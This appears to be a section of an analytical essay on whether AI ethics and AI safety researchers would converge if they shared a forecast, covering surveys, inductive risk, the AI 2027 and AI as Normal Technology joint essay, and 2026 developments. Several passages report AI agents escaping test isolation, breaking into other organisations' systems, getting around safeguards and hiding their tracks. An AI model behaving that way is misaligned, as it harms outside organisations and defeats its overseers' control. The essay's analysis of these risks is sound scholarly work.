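The best-known numbers come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of them said 5 per cent or more. Some researchers objected to the survey itself. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many of the questions seemed to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google's ethics team, pointed out that the survey had left out the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES.

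A team at University College London (UCL) thought that surveys of this kind treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hide how uncertain researchers are and how much their views vary. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the team's own survey, which instead asked researchers to name their own concerns. The two surveys compare as follows.

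| | Extinction survey (October 2023) | UCL survey (June and July 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | About 20,000 authors from six leading venues | 99,516 authors from an online archive of papers |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Response rate | 15% | 4%, or 7.6% counting everybody who started |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Main question | How likely is extinction or something similar? | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
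| Headline result | Median of 5% (10% in one version) | 3% most worried about existential risk |

The UCL team read 3,718 written answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three per answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and jobs (7.1 per cent). The team cites the 3 per cent for existential risk to counter the safety community's focus on "long-term, speculative risks".

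But the two headline results are compatible. A researcher who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction and is certain that AI will spread misinformation may well name misinformation rather than extinction. Few named bias (4.5 per cent) or privacy (4 per cent) either, and no one would take that as evidence against the ethics community's concerns. The 3 per cent for existential risk also depends on how the coders divided the answers into categories. "Alignment and control" (4 per cent), "advanced AI" (2 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1 per cent) were counted separately. Together with existential risk they come to about 10 per cent, close to the figure for malicious use, although some answers may have been counted twice. Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent "doesn't tell the full story".

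The most useful evidence on the convergence claim comes from comparing two groups in the UCL survey. About half of the respondents thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment (5 against 1 per cent), more likely to name privacy (5 against 2 per cent), and much less likely to name hype (2 against 10 per cent). So people who expect more capable AI worry about different things, as the convergence claim predicts, and they don't seem to neglect present harms as a result. But about 95 per cent of those who thought AGI inevitable named something other than existential risk or alignment.

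Katja Grace, who led the extinction survey, defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk, and people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, so the result probably did not arise because worried researchers were more likely to respond. She concedes that researchers' forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable. She and the critics mainly disagree about whether unreliable numbers are better than none.

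### Deciding without a number

Grace answers that "policy decisions are big bets on guesses about the future, implicitly". A government that rushes a technology has guessed that the dangers are small compared with the benefits, even if nobody wrote the guess down. She prefers the stated guesses of many well-informed people to the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus, uses this argument against Narayanan and Kapoor. If they call a risk "negligible", Hickman wants to know what probability they mean, since people understand such words very differently. Stated probabilities also let others see a forecaster's views change. In the winter before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, some headlines said that Russia would not or probably would not invade, and President Biden called an invasion a "distinct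 possibility", while the Metaculus forecast rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent in mid-February. This example supports forecasting wars, which have many precedents, and the forecast could be checked within weeks. Forecasts of AI extinction have no precedents to draw on and can't be checked so soon.

The argument about hidden guesses also proves a little less than it seems to. People who decide not to act need only believe that the probability is too low to make acting worthwhile, and they can believe that without an exact figure. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This is sensible as long as such policies are enough. But pausing development of the largest models might be right if the risk is 20 per cent and foolish if it is 0.1 per cent, so a government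 that has to decide about a pause must judge how large the risk is.

In a longer essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Better measurements then ruled out an impact. They say a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different because it mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation is unlikely to resolve it.

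*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, objects to this distinction. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16 to 40 per cent, and unknown facts, such as whether China plans to invade Taiwan, could change them greatly. The paper concludes that AI is a harder case than nuclear war but not a different kind of case.

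That seems right about the definition, but the difference in degree is large. The upper end of the nuclear range is 2.5 times the lower end, while for the AI specialists in the tournament the upper end was 48 times the lower. The comparison is rough because the questions and forecasters were different, but it suggests that people have much better grounds for an estimate about nuclear war than for one about AI.

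The AI Futures Project also argues that, even if the distinction held, it would be a mistake to set speculative risks aside. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought on the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from the rising case numbers and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought that the world seldom changes so fast and distrusted the extrapolation, even if they could not say where it went wrong. Waiting until the base-raters were convinced would have meant waiting until the virus was everywhere. The group admits that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing, but it objects to treating great uncertainty as proof of safety.

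Narayanan and Kapoor do not quite do that. They want governments to respond to new evidence, and calling the asteroid's risk speculative was a reason to keep watching it. But astronomers could safely watch YR4 for years before any impact, whereas conclusive evidence of a risk from AI might not come until the disaster happens.

Someone can share the safety community's fears and also much of its critics' view of evidence. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence defends science's strict rules of evidence, although its author fears an AI catastrophe. The author compares them to the rules that stop a court from hearing rumours, even informative ones. Strict rules make consensus slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, about eighty years before scientists came close to a consensus. But the author thinks relaxing the rules would be more likely to produce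 vaccine bans than thoughtful AI regulation. The author still thinks the strict rules "have a serious chance of getting us killed" in the case of AI, which changes faster than researchers can study it, and hopes researchers can reach a consensus in time.

### Which mistake is worse?

The American philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic statement of inductive risk in 1953. He argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely and somebody has to decide when it is strong enough. The claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison should require much stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone.

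Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that such judgements also enter at earlier stages of research. In studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, pathologists had to decide whether ambiguous marks on slides of rat liver were tumours. Counting the doubtful marks as tumours makes regulators less likely to leave a dangerous chemical unregulated, but more likely to restrict a harmless one.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists could report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. This is roughly what AI forecasters try to do. But a forecaster who has only a vague range in mind still has to pick a number to report, and may pick a higher one because underestimating the danger seems worse.

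Suppose that Asha and Ben have seen the same evidence. Both think there is a 5 per cent chance that the next generation of AI models will cause a catastrophe unless governments restrict them, and for simplicity both assume that a restriction would work. They could make the mistake of allowing dangerous models or the mistake of restricting safe ones. Restriction is the better choice if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *R*,

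where *p* is the probability of danger, *M* is the harm of missing a real danger and *R* is the harm of a needless restriction. The two sides are equal when *p* = *R* / (*R* + *M*), which is the threshold for acting.

| | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of missing a real danger, if a needless restriction counts as 1 | 99 | 4 |
| Threshold for acting | 1% | 20% |
| Expected harm of allowing the models at 5% | 4.95 | 0.20 |
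| Expected harm of restricting them at 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Asha would restrict the models and Ben would allow them, even though they agree on the probability. New evidence would lead them to the same decision only if it moved their shared estimate below 1 per cent or above 20 per cent.

This may not be a pure difference in values. If the catastrophe is human extinction, hardly anybody would call it only four times as bad as an unnecessary law. Ben may have a factual reason for his ratio, for example that he expects restrictions to leave a few companies in control of AI permanently. Or he may weigh the two harms exactly as Asha does but doubt that restrictions work. If he thought they would prevent only about 4 per cent of such catastrophes, his threshold would still be 20 per cent. To find out whether he and Asha disagree about morality, somebody would have to ask him what he thinks a needless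 restriction would do and how well a justified one would work.

The communities do not divide neatly over thresholds either. Raji and colleagues think that products that do not work should not be sold, and they approve of American guidance that does not assume medical software works. Safety researchers who want developers to show that a powerful model is safe before releasing it also put the burden of proof on the company. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want restrictions. Many people in both communities may therefore agree about who must prove what, but disagree about which products are dangerous enough for the rule to matter.

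### Could track records settle it?

How well a method predicts is a factual question, and there is now some evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants in the 2022 tournament on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall, but both underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists had given probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 per cent to the results that AI achieved on three standard tests, while superforecasters had given 9, 7 and 20 per cent.

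This is a reason to trust the specialists a little more about the speed of AI progress, though three tests are not many. It is much weaker support for their higher estimates of extinction risk, because those also depend on what very capable AI would do and how people would respond, which no test score measures. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can earn trust in their predictions of milestones. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast of a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but were unmoved because the question defined parity as performance in graduate exams.

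Arguments from mechanism have a mixed record as well. Planned Obsolescence recalls that people used to debate whether anybody would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised. Developers have since done all three, and there are thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards to finish a task. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out on AI as Normal Technology that AI companions and the psychological harm of flattering chatbots took most observers by surprise. They think such effects come from how people and technology interact, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. That favours the ethics community's habit of studying systems in use.

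The dispute over evidence is therefore partly about facts, and better records could narrow it. Documented cases of AI agents evading safeguards may help more than another survey of probability estimates, because ethics researchers already accept documented cases as evidence. But even a perfect forecasting record could not settle how sure a government should be before it restricts people's freedom, or whom it must convince first, because those questions are partly moral.

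## When forecasts came closer and the evidence changed, did positions move?

In July 2025, people who disagree about the future of AI spent two days at a workshop looking for a strongly held disagreement about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then persuaded five authors to write down what they agreed on. Three of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, had written *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI progress. The other two, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had written its best-known rival, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

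In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay in which people with opposed expectations about AI agreed on a forecast for the next few years. This allowed a small test of whether sharing a forecast changes positions, though nobody can run that test on two whole communities. The following year brought new evidence, as AI improved quickly and its developers disclosed some alarming incidents. If differing forecasts are what divide people, both the shared forecast and the new evidence should have changed some positions.

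### What the opponents agreed on

Much of the joint essay depends on the term "strong AGI", which it defines as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate with other systems at least as well as the best humans, and that can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. The authors agreed that until such a system exists, AI will behave like other technologies. When it automates one task, the people who did it will probably move to another, and the steps that AI cannot yet do will hold back the rest. They also agreed that "things would not be normal at all" if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful.

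They agreed that AI might outscore human experts on all the standard tests by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would be very surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They expected the world at the start of that year to look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently.

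Narayanan and Kapoor agreed to this forecast because they don't expect strong AGI any time soon, whereas Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland of *AI 2027* agreed "only barely". Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. The five therefore couldn't have made a joint forecast for a date much later than early 2029.

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, those medians had been 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for the other two, so all three authors had since lengthened their timelines by two to four years. If the convergence claim is right, safety researchers who do this should move towards present harms. The joint essay shows little sign of that move, as it does not mention bias, surveillance or the treatment of data workers. But the change in timelines was small, and somebody who still thinks superintelligence will more likely than not arrive within ten years has little reason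 to change what they work on.

The authors also agree on much of the policy. They all think alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They think no current system should have autonomous control over nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They want developers of the most advanced models to be required to disclose their safety measures, let independent auditors in and protect whistleblowers, and they think governments need their own experts. They also think it would be dangerous for a company to make rapid progress in secret, and that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.

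What they still disputed was mostly about the period after 2029.

| Question | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company build strong AGI in its laboratory? | Probably, and within about ten years | No, because it would need long experience of the real world |
| What do top scores on tests show? | Some are important evidence that AI will soon automate AI research | Not that AI can do the job: people will outperform it in many jobs for at least 50 years |
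| What happens if AI can improve itself? | Its abilities grow explosively | Other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, may hold it back |
| Can people control very capable AI without aligning it? | Not once it is far beyond human ability | Yes, with other safeguards |

The shared forecast may not explain the shared policy, because the authors deliberately chose measures they considered sensible in any possible future, and people don't need the same forecast to agree on those. They did not discuss whether governments should pause or limit the training of the largest models. In a post on AI as Normal Technology two months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had contrasted "relatively 'easy'" policies with the "much more radical measures" that people worried about imminent superintelligence want. The agreement about the next three years did not address that larger dispute. A defender of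 the convergence claim can fairly say this was to be expected, since the five authors still disagreed about everything that would make a pause worthwhile.

### A causal model instead of a date

Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with the *AI 2027* authors looks like one about timelines, but they say it is about how technology affects the world. In their view, both benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, and a long chain of events connects the two:

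1. A company trains a more capable model.
2. Somebody turns the new capability into a useful product.
3. People learn to use the product well.
4. Organisations, professions and laws change to make room for it.

Each stage has its own maximum speed, and better models mostly speed up the first. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. The last stage can take decades. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everybody can see the drawbacks.

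If this is right, faster progress in the laboratory is only weak evidence about what will happen outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that their essay became more popular after GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, but they did not welcome the new supporters, because they had never argued that progress would stall. By the same reasoning, they wrote, "a new breakthrough announced tomorrow" should not make anybody more sceptical of their view.

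Narayanan and Kapoor's theory is falsifiable, even though no breakthrough can count against it. As they say, rapid deployment of strong AGI would refute it. They have also predicted that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Some evidence supports their theory. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but its predictions about the effects on society mostly went wrong, as Kokotajlo has conceded.

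But the two sides also disagree about what is happening now. Narayanan and Kapoor "completely disagree" with people who think that companies and the public are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology. They add that each side seems to grow more certain as more evidence comes out. This is a problem for the convergence claim, because it is hard to see how the communities could come to share a forecast if the same evidence makes both surer they were right.

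They don't share a crux either. Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, thinks a great deal depends on recursive self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better one. He was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor hardly mentioned it. They explained that they had left it out because a self-improving AI would still run into every obstacle outside the laboratory. Two people could therefore agree that AI will match the best human researchers in 2028 and still disagree about whether 2029 will be very different. Their disagreement would be about other facts, such as how quickly institutions change.

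Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety rests on the claim that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They point out that one can accept this argument and reject their argument about the economy, or the reverse. For example, someone could be confident that hospitals and law firms will adopt AI slowly and still worry that an agent will escape from the company that built it.

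That worry became less hypothetical in 2026. Futrelle (2026) recounts in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that several leading developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The agents were not yet part of any product, so outsiders suffered the damage before the stage at which, on the deployment model, the risks arise. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running an agent with a route to the internet is already a kind of deployment. That seems reasonable, but it brings the danger much closer to the laboratory, where slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not protect anyone.

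### An expectation that lasted nine months

One part of the shared forecast failed quickly. All five authors had expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but in August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had produced new results on ten major open problems in mathematics. According to the announcement, which thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000. The model found the results itself, and people used it to help write them up.

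This supports *AI 2027* to some extent, since it had treated a much faster scenario as plausible. It doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's causal model, because a proof demonstrates a capability and has not yet changed how anybody lives. But the episode shows that a forecast in a joint statement can be wrong even when opponents agree on it, since here they had all made the same mistake.

Narayanan still denies that such progress will lead to an explosion. When Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research work AI had automated, he replied that handing over tasks is not the same as automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He pointed to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code in many companies, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects the same in other intellectual work, with AI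 taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the work in between that is hard to specify.

On recursive self-improvement, however, his emphasis has changed. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI researchers were nowhere near achieving it, and mentioned in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if researchers did achieve it. The following July, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a large machine-learning conference that the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He said people should take it seriously, though he still thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work. That November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced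 a research organisation that will study, among other things, how likely recursive self-improvement is.

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to restrict AI development. Two years later, Narayanan called "full" recursive self-improvement a better target for regulation than computing power. He considers the steps that still need people essential to keeping control, because they give people a chance to notice problems and intervene. That kind of self-improvement would remove people from those steps.

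As AI became more capable, two critics of the safety community paid more attention to one of that community's main worries, and nothing suggests that they revised their moral views first. The change is modest, and they would probably say it follows from what they always believed, but it is the kind of change that the convergence claim predicts.

Narayanan and Kapoor are not typical of the AI ethics community, though. They describe themselves as enthusiastic early adopters of AI, and wrote that only people inside "the Silicon Valley bubble" could mistake their view for scepticism. Other critics find their view far too friendly to AI. Watters (2026), who writes about educational technology, rejects the label "normal" in her talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. Many ethics researchers would also refuse to sign the joint essay's statement that the spread of AI is generally good. Timnit Gebru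 thinks companies should not have released their current models to the public.

### The critics of 2023 three years later

Gebru is the best-known test case because she has commented on AI risk for years, including at length in the autumn of 2026. Her view has hardly changed. In 2023 she, Emily Bender and their co-authors dismissed the core of the pause letter as hype and called powerful digital minds imaginary. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru complained that executives were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. A month later she told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that "magical machine gods don't exist". She also called the warnings of 2026 "the same old, same old, basically, with more money", comparing them with the open letters of 2015 and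 2023.

Gebru gave her reasons at greater length to The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, in an interview that the financial site 东方财富网 (Eastmoney) republished in October 2026. She said the most notorious incident of that summer happened because OpenAI had trained models to exploit security flaws and tested them without isolating them properly, and the models did what they had been trained to do. She found it absurd to describe this as a superpowerful AI escaping. She thought the incident showed that the company lacked basic safety practices, and that the story of a rogue model helped it avoid blame.

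Futrelle reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the incident, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The two reactions differ sharply, but the facts behind them are compatible. A company can be careless about isolation, and its agents can also do things that nobody asked for. *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* (Wright, 2026) reports a United Nations panel's conclusion that agents with a seemingly harmless task can set themselves dangerous sub-goals and try to hide their tracks. Gebru's explanation accounts well for how the agents got out, but less well for what they did next. Cotra also worries that the next warning may be less clear, because future swarms of agents could cover their tracks better and companies could conceal such problems instead of fixing them. Finding out who misconfigured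 a test in July would not remove that worry.

Gebru also maintains that language models remain "stochastic parrots". She told The Paper that companies have added a lot to the raw models of a few years ago without changing the underlying mechanism, so nobody can count on a chatbot's statement even when it is true. In an earlier interview with The Markup, she said that calling models intelligent lets companies give up their responsibility to build safe systems. She makes the same argument in 2026, almost word for word.

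Part of Gebru's scepticism comes from how companies do research. She told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that the field was "corporate-driven and sloppy", and gave the example of researchers testing models on their training data. A model that has seen the answers can get a high score without being able to do much. This is a good reason to distrust many test results, but it does not apply to the mathematics. The solutions to open problems could not have been in the training data, because nobody had them. OpenAI's model also formalised its arguments, meaning it wrote them in a form that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians don't have to take the company's word for them.

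Gebru told The Paper that she gives no credence to anything said by people who leave the AI companies and warn about the danger. She said that if they have something to show, they should publish it with their data and code so that other researchers can examine it. This standard is demanding, but it makes clear what would count as evidence. The proofs come much closer to meeting it than a resignation letter does. But they are evidence of ability, and she could accept all of them and still see no reason to think a machine will ever want to take over.

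Emily Bender has not changed her position either. In May 2026, before the incidents, she told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In September, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) offered anxious readers a list of books, articles and podcasts in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*. They quoted Bender and Hanna's book, which calls the evidence for doom "thin— we'd say even nonexistent", and evidently saw no need to revise it. They also recommended a WIRED interview in which Gebru says the talk of doom is meant to distract people, and an appearance by Heidy Khlaaf, a security expert who joined the AI Now Institute in 2024. Khlaaf complained that Anthropic had used "purposely vague language" about the dangers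 of its Mythos model.

When three chief executives called for AI development to slow down, some people wondered whether they meant it. The journalist Natasha Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that their sincerity hardly mattered. She wrote that talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms, and that it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

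Lennard's argument, like Whittaker's complaint about hijacked attention, depends less on a forecast than Gebru's or Bender's does. She could still make it if she came to believe the danger was real, though she would have a harder time calling the subject a distraction. The earlier evidence that people can worry about extinction and bias at once does not refute her argument, which is about what powerful people want the public to discuss.

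### The people who did move

A list of famous critics who have not changed their minds is poor evidence by itself. They are few, and they have defended their views in books and speeches, so they would lose a lot by changing them. An unknown researcher who quietly switched from auditing hiring software to studying AI agents would not be on the list. It is therefore worth looking for people who changed positions, including some outside the research communities.

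Senator Bernie Sanders is one person whose position moved, though much of the evidence comes from critics of the change. He has spent his career on low pay and the power of large companies, concerns he shares with many AI ethics researchers. In 2026 he held a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Bender and colleagues list a podcast episode about what they call his "descent into doomerism", and complain of policymakers "who should know better". His example suggests that somebody can hold egalitarian views and take the danger seriously, as the convergence claim implies. But Sanders is a politician, and he may have been responding to voters who became frightened before he did.

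Futrelle's article appeared in *The Nation* on 14 September 2026, the same day as Lennard's in *The Intercept*. Both publications are on the American left and deeply suspicious of technology billionaires. Lennard treated the warnings as a diversion, while Futrelle took the summer's incidents as proof that the risk was real. His article had a headline addressed to "AI risk deniers" and a summary with the words "be afraid, and regulate aggressively". The contrast suggests that political values alone don't decide how people react to such news. However, Futrelle may always have believed in the risk, in which case the incidents did not change his mind.

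The movement was limited. Narayanan and Kapoor shifted somewhat, Sanders shifted more, and the critics who had been most hostile to the safety community in 2023 didn't move. This shouldn't count as support for the persistence claim, which is about what people would do if they shared a forecast, because Gebru and Bender plainly don't share one with the safety community. Gebru thinks that the systems are unreliable and that nobody has described a catastrophe consistent with the laws of physics, and anyone who believes that has good reason to keep her old priorities, whatever her values.

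The events of 2026 weakened the hope that the two sides would soon share a forecast. The year's rapid progress and frightening incidents were about as strong as the evidence is likely to get before an actual disaster, yet some of the most influential critics didn't change their positions. Many safety researchers would say that these critics are ignoring clear evidence. The critics would say that the companies supplied most of that evidence and had reasons to exaggerate it. On either account, the dispute is about facts, but there is little hope of settling it quickly.

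Gebru may also agree with the safety community about the stakes more than her rhetoric suggests. The Paper asked her about American press reports that a military AI system had wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material, and that forces had been preparing to board it before an officer discovered the mistake. She answered that if such an error started a war between two countries, everyone's life would be in danger. She was describing a catastrophe caused by people trusting an unreliable AI system rather than by a highly intelligent one defeating them, so a survey that asked only about superintelligence would record her as unconcerned.

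### One policy, several reasons

The merchant ship case also shows that people who explain a danger differently can want the same rule. Gebru thinks nobody should use such systems in military decisions without thorough validation, because the systems make things up. *AI 2027* favors keeping AI away from critical systems because it may be misaligned in ways that tests don't detect. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main limits on AI's power should lie outside the AI, so they would restrict what it can control even if it seemed well behaved.

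In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of agreement an "incompletely theorized agreement", meaning that people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Judges often agree that one side should win a case while holding incompatible theories of law. People may want to protect an endangered species because they think it has value in itself, because an ecosystem depends on it or because it might yield a medicine. Sunstein considered such agreements a strength of a divided society, since people can work together without first settling their deepest disagreements.

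Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021, arguing that researchers concerned with near-term problems and those concerned with long-term ones could work together on selected policies while keeping their separate perspectives. Narayanan and Kapoor came to a similar view from experience. They think common ground on policy matters more than shared beliefs, but warn that even the easy measures will be very hard to achieve.

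In Stevenson's terms, the parties here agree in attitude but not in belief. This does not support the convergence claim, because their forecasts have not converged. It does make the claim less important, since many useful laws may not have to wait for the parties to agree on a forecast.

Such agreements can end when circumstances change. If AI systems stopped generating false information, Gebru's main reason for keeping them out of military decisions would weaken, while a safety researcher might grow more alarmed, because a misaligned system is more dangerous when it is competent. *AI 2027* leaves open the possibility of handing important decisions over to an AI system if researchers could demonstrate that it was aligned, but somebody who thinks that only people should decide whom to bomb would still refuse.

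Agreements between the two camps also tend to break down over details. Gebru doubts that companies proposing to "slow down" AI mean what she would mean by it. She wants enough time for proper testing, but dislikes the suggestion that AI can develop in only one direction and the only choice is how fast. She would rather see small organisations around the world build small models for particular tasks. The joint essay supports independent auditors, and Gebru also wants outsiders to examine the companies. But a law requiring an independent auditor has to define who counts as one, and the safety community's usual candidate is METR, which Gebru does not consider independent.

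## Would agreement on the risk settle whom to trust with it?

A forecast about AI does not determine who counts as an independent auditor, which is a question about people and institutions. Suppose both communities accepted a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2032. They would have the shared forecast that the convergence claim requires, and about five years to act on it. Each would probably turn first to the remedies it already favours, and those remedies rely on different people to use power well.

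### Two sets of remedies

Ethics researchers have tended to support remedies that let outsiders restrain AI companies. Safety researchers have put more effort into finding out whether a particular model is dangerous and making sure somebody stops it if it is. Many people support some measures of both kinds.

| Remedy | Mostly associated with | How it might reduce the risk | Who must have power and use it well |
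|---|---|---|---|
| Liability under existing law | Ethics | Companies take care because they pay for damage | Courts, and victims able to prove what harmed them |
| Competition law | Ethics | No company outgrows its regulators | Competition authorities and judges |
| Labour organising | Ethics | Workers refuse to build or use dangerous systems | Workers whom employers cannot easily replace |
| Limits on data centres | Ethics | Developers have less computing power | Residents and planning authorities |
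| Capability tests | Safety | Testers spot a dangerous model before its release | Testers with real access, and somebody who acts on their results |
| Company safety frameworks | Safety | A developer slows down if its safeguards fall behind | The developer |
| Licensing | Safety | Nobody may train or release the largest models without permission | A regulator that understands the models and can say no |
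| International pause | Safety | All the leading developers stop together | A few governments that can make a deal and check on each other |

Some of these would work badly against a catastrophe due within five years. Liability is weak because no court can make a company pay more than it owns. At $10 million a life, the American figure Jones used, the deaths of 8.2 billion people would cost $82 quadrillion. A company worth $1 trillion could pay about 1/82,000 of that, and no one would survive to sue. Lawsuits over smaller disasters may still help, since precautions that stop an AI agent from breaking into a company could also stop something worse. Safety advocates have begun to take an interest in such lawsuits. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control.

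Competition law is slow. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020 and won in 2024, so a similar case against an AI company might not produce a ruling before 2030. Many safety researchers would also fear that splitting one large developer into several would make companies race more recklessly. An ethics researcher could reply that the companies are racing anyway, and that nobody can stop a company that has grown more powerful than its regulators.

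Limits on data centres seem a better candidate for common ground. A resident can object to a data centre's electricity use without having an opinion about superintelligence, and slower construction also slows the training of larger models. The newsletter AI News Digest (2026) reports that local opposition had stalled $130 billion worth of projects by then, though that is a rough figure from a brief item. But a council can't stop companies from building in another state.

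Labour organising has so far had little to do with catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covers a July 2026 open letter that called for control over the pace of AI development. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so it is a weak example of labour organising.

The safety community's remedies require more trust in a few institutions. A company safety framework requires the most, because the developer writes the rule, judges its own compliance and decides what happens next. Licensing relies on governments, which have some power over developers. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 days after its release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. But a licensing office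 would need staff who understand such models, and many of those staff would have worked, or would hope to work, for the companies it licenses.

A shared forecast would help by ruling out some remedies as too slow or too weak, but people still wouldn't know which courts, regulators, workers or companies will do what is required of them.

### The argument from power

The AI Now Institute has made the fullest case that the companies' power is the main problem. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) point out that since about 2012 developers have improved their models largely by using more data and computing power, which favours the firms that already own both. Newer companies depend on those firms for money and computing power. Microsoft backs OpenAI, for example, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic. The same firms hire much of the talent and have a dominant presence at research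 conferences, so they also influence what researchers study.

Employers, banks, landlords and immigration authorities then use the products on people who never agreed to it and often can't contest the result. Brennan and colleagues say their argument is true "whether or not the technology even works well". Even a hiring program that works perfectly gives the employer more control over the applicant.

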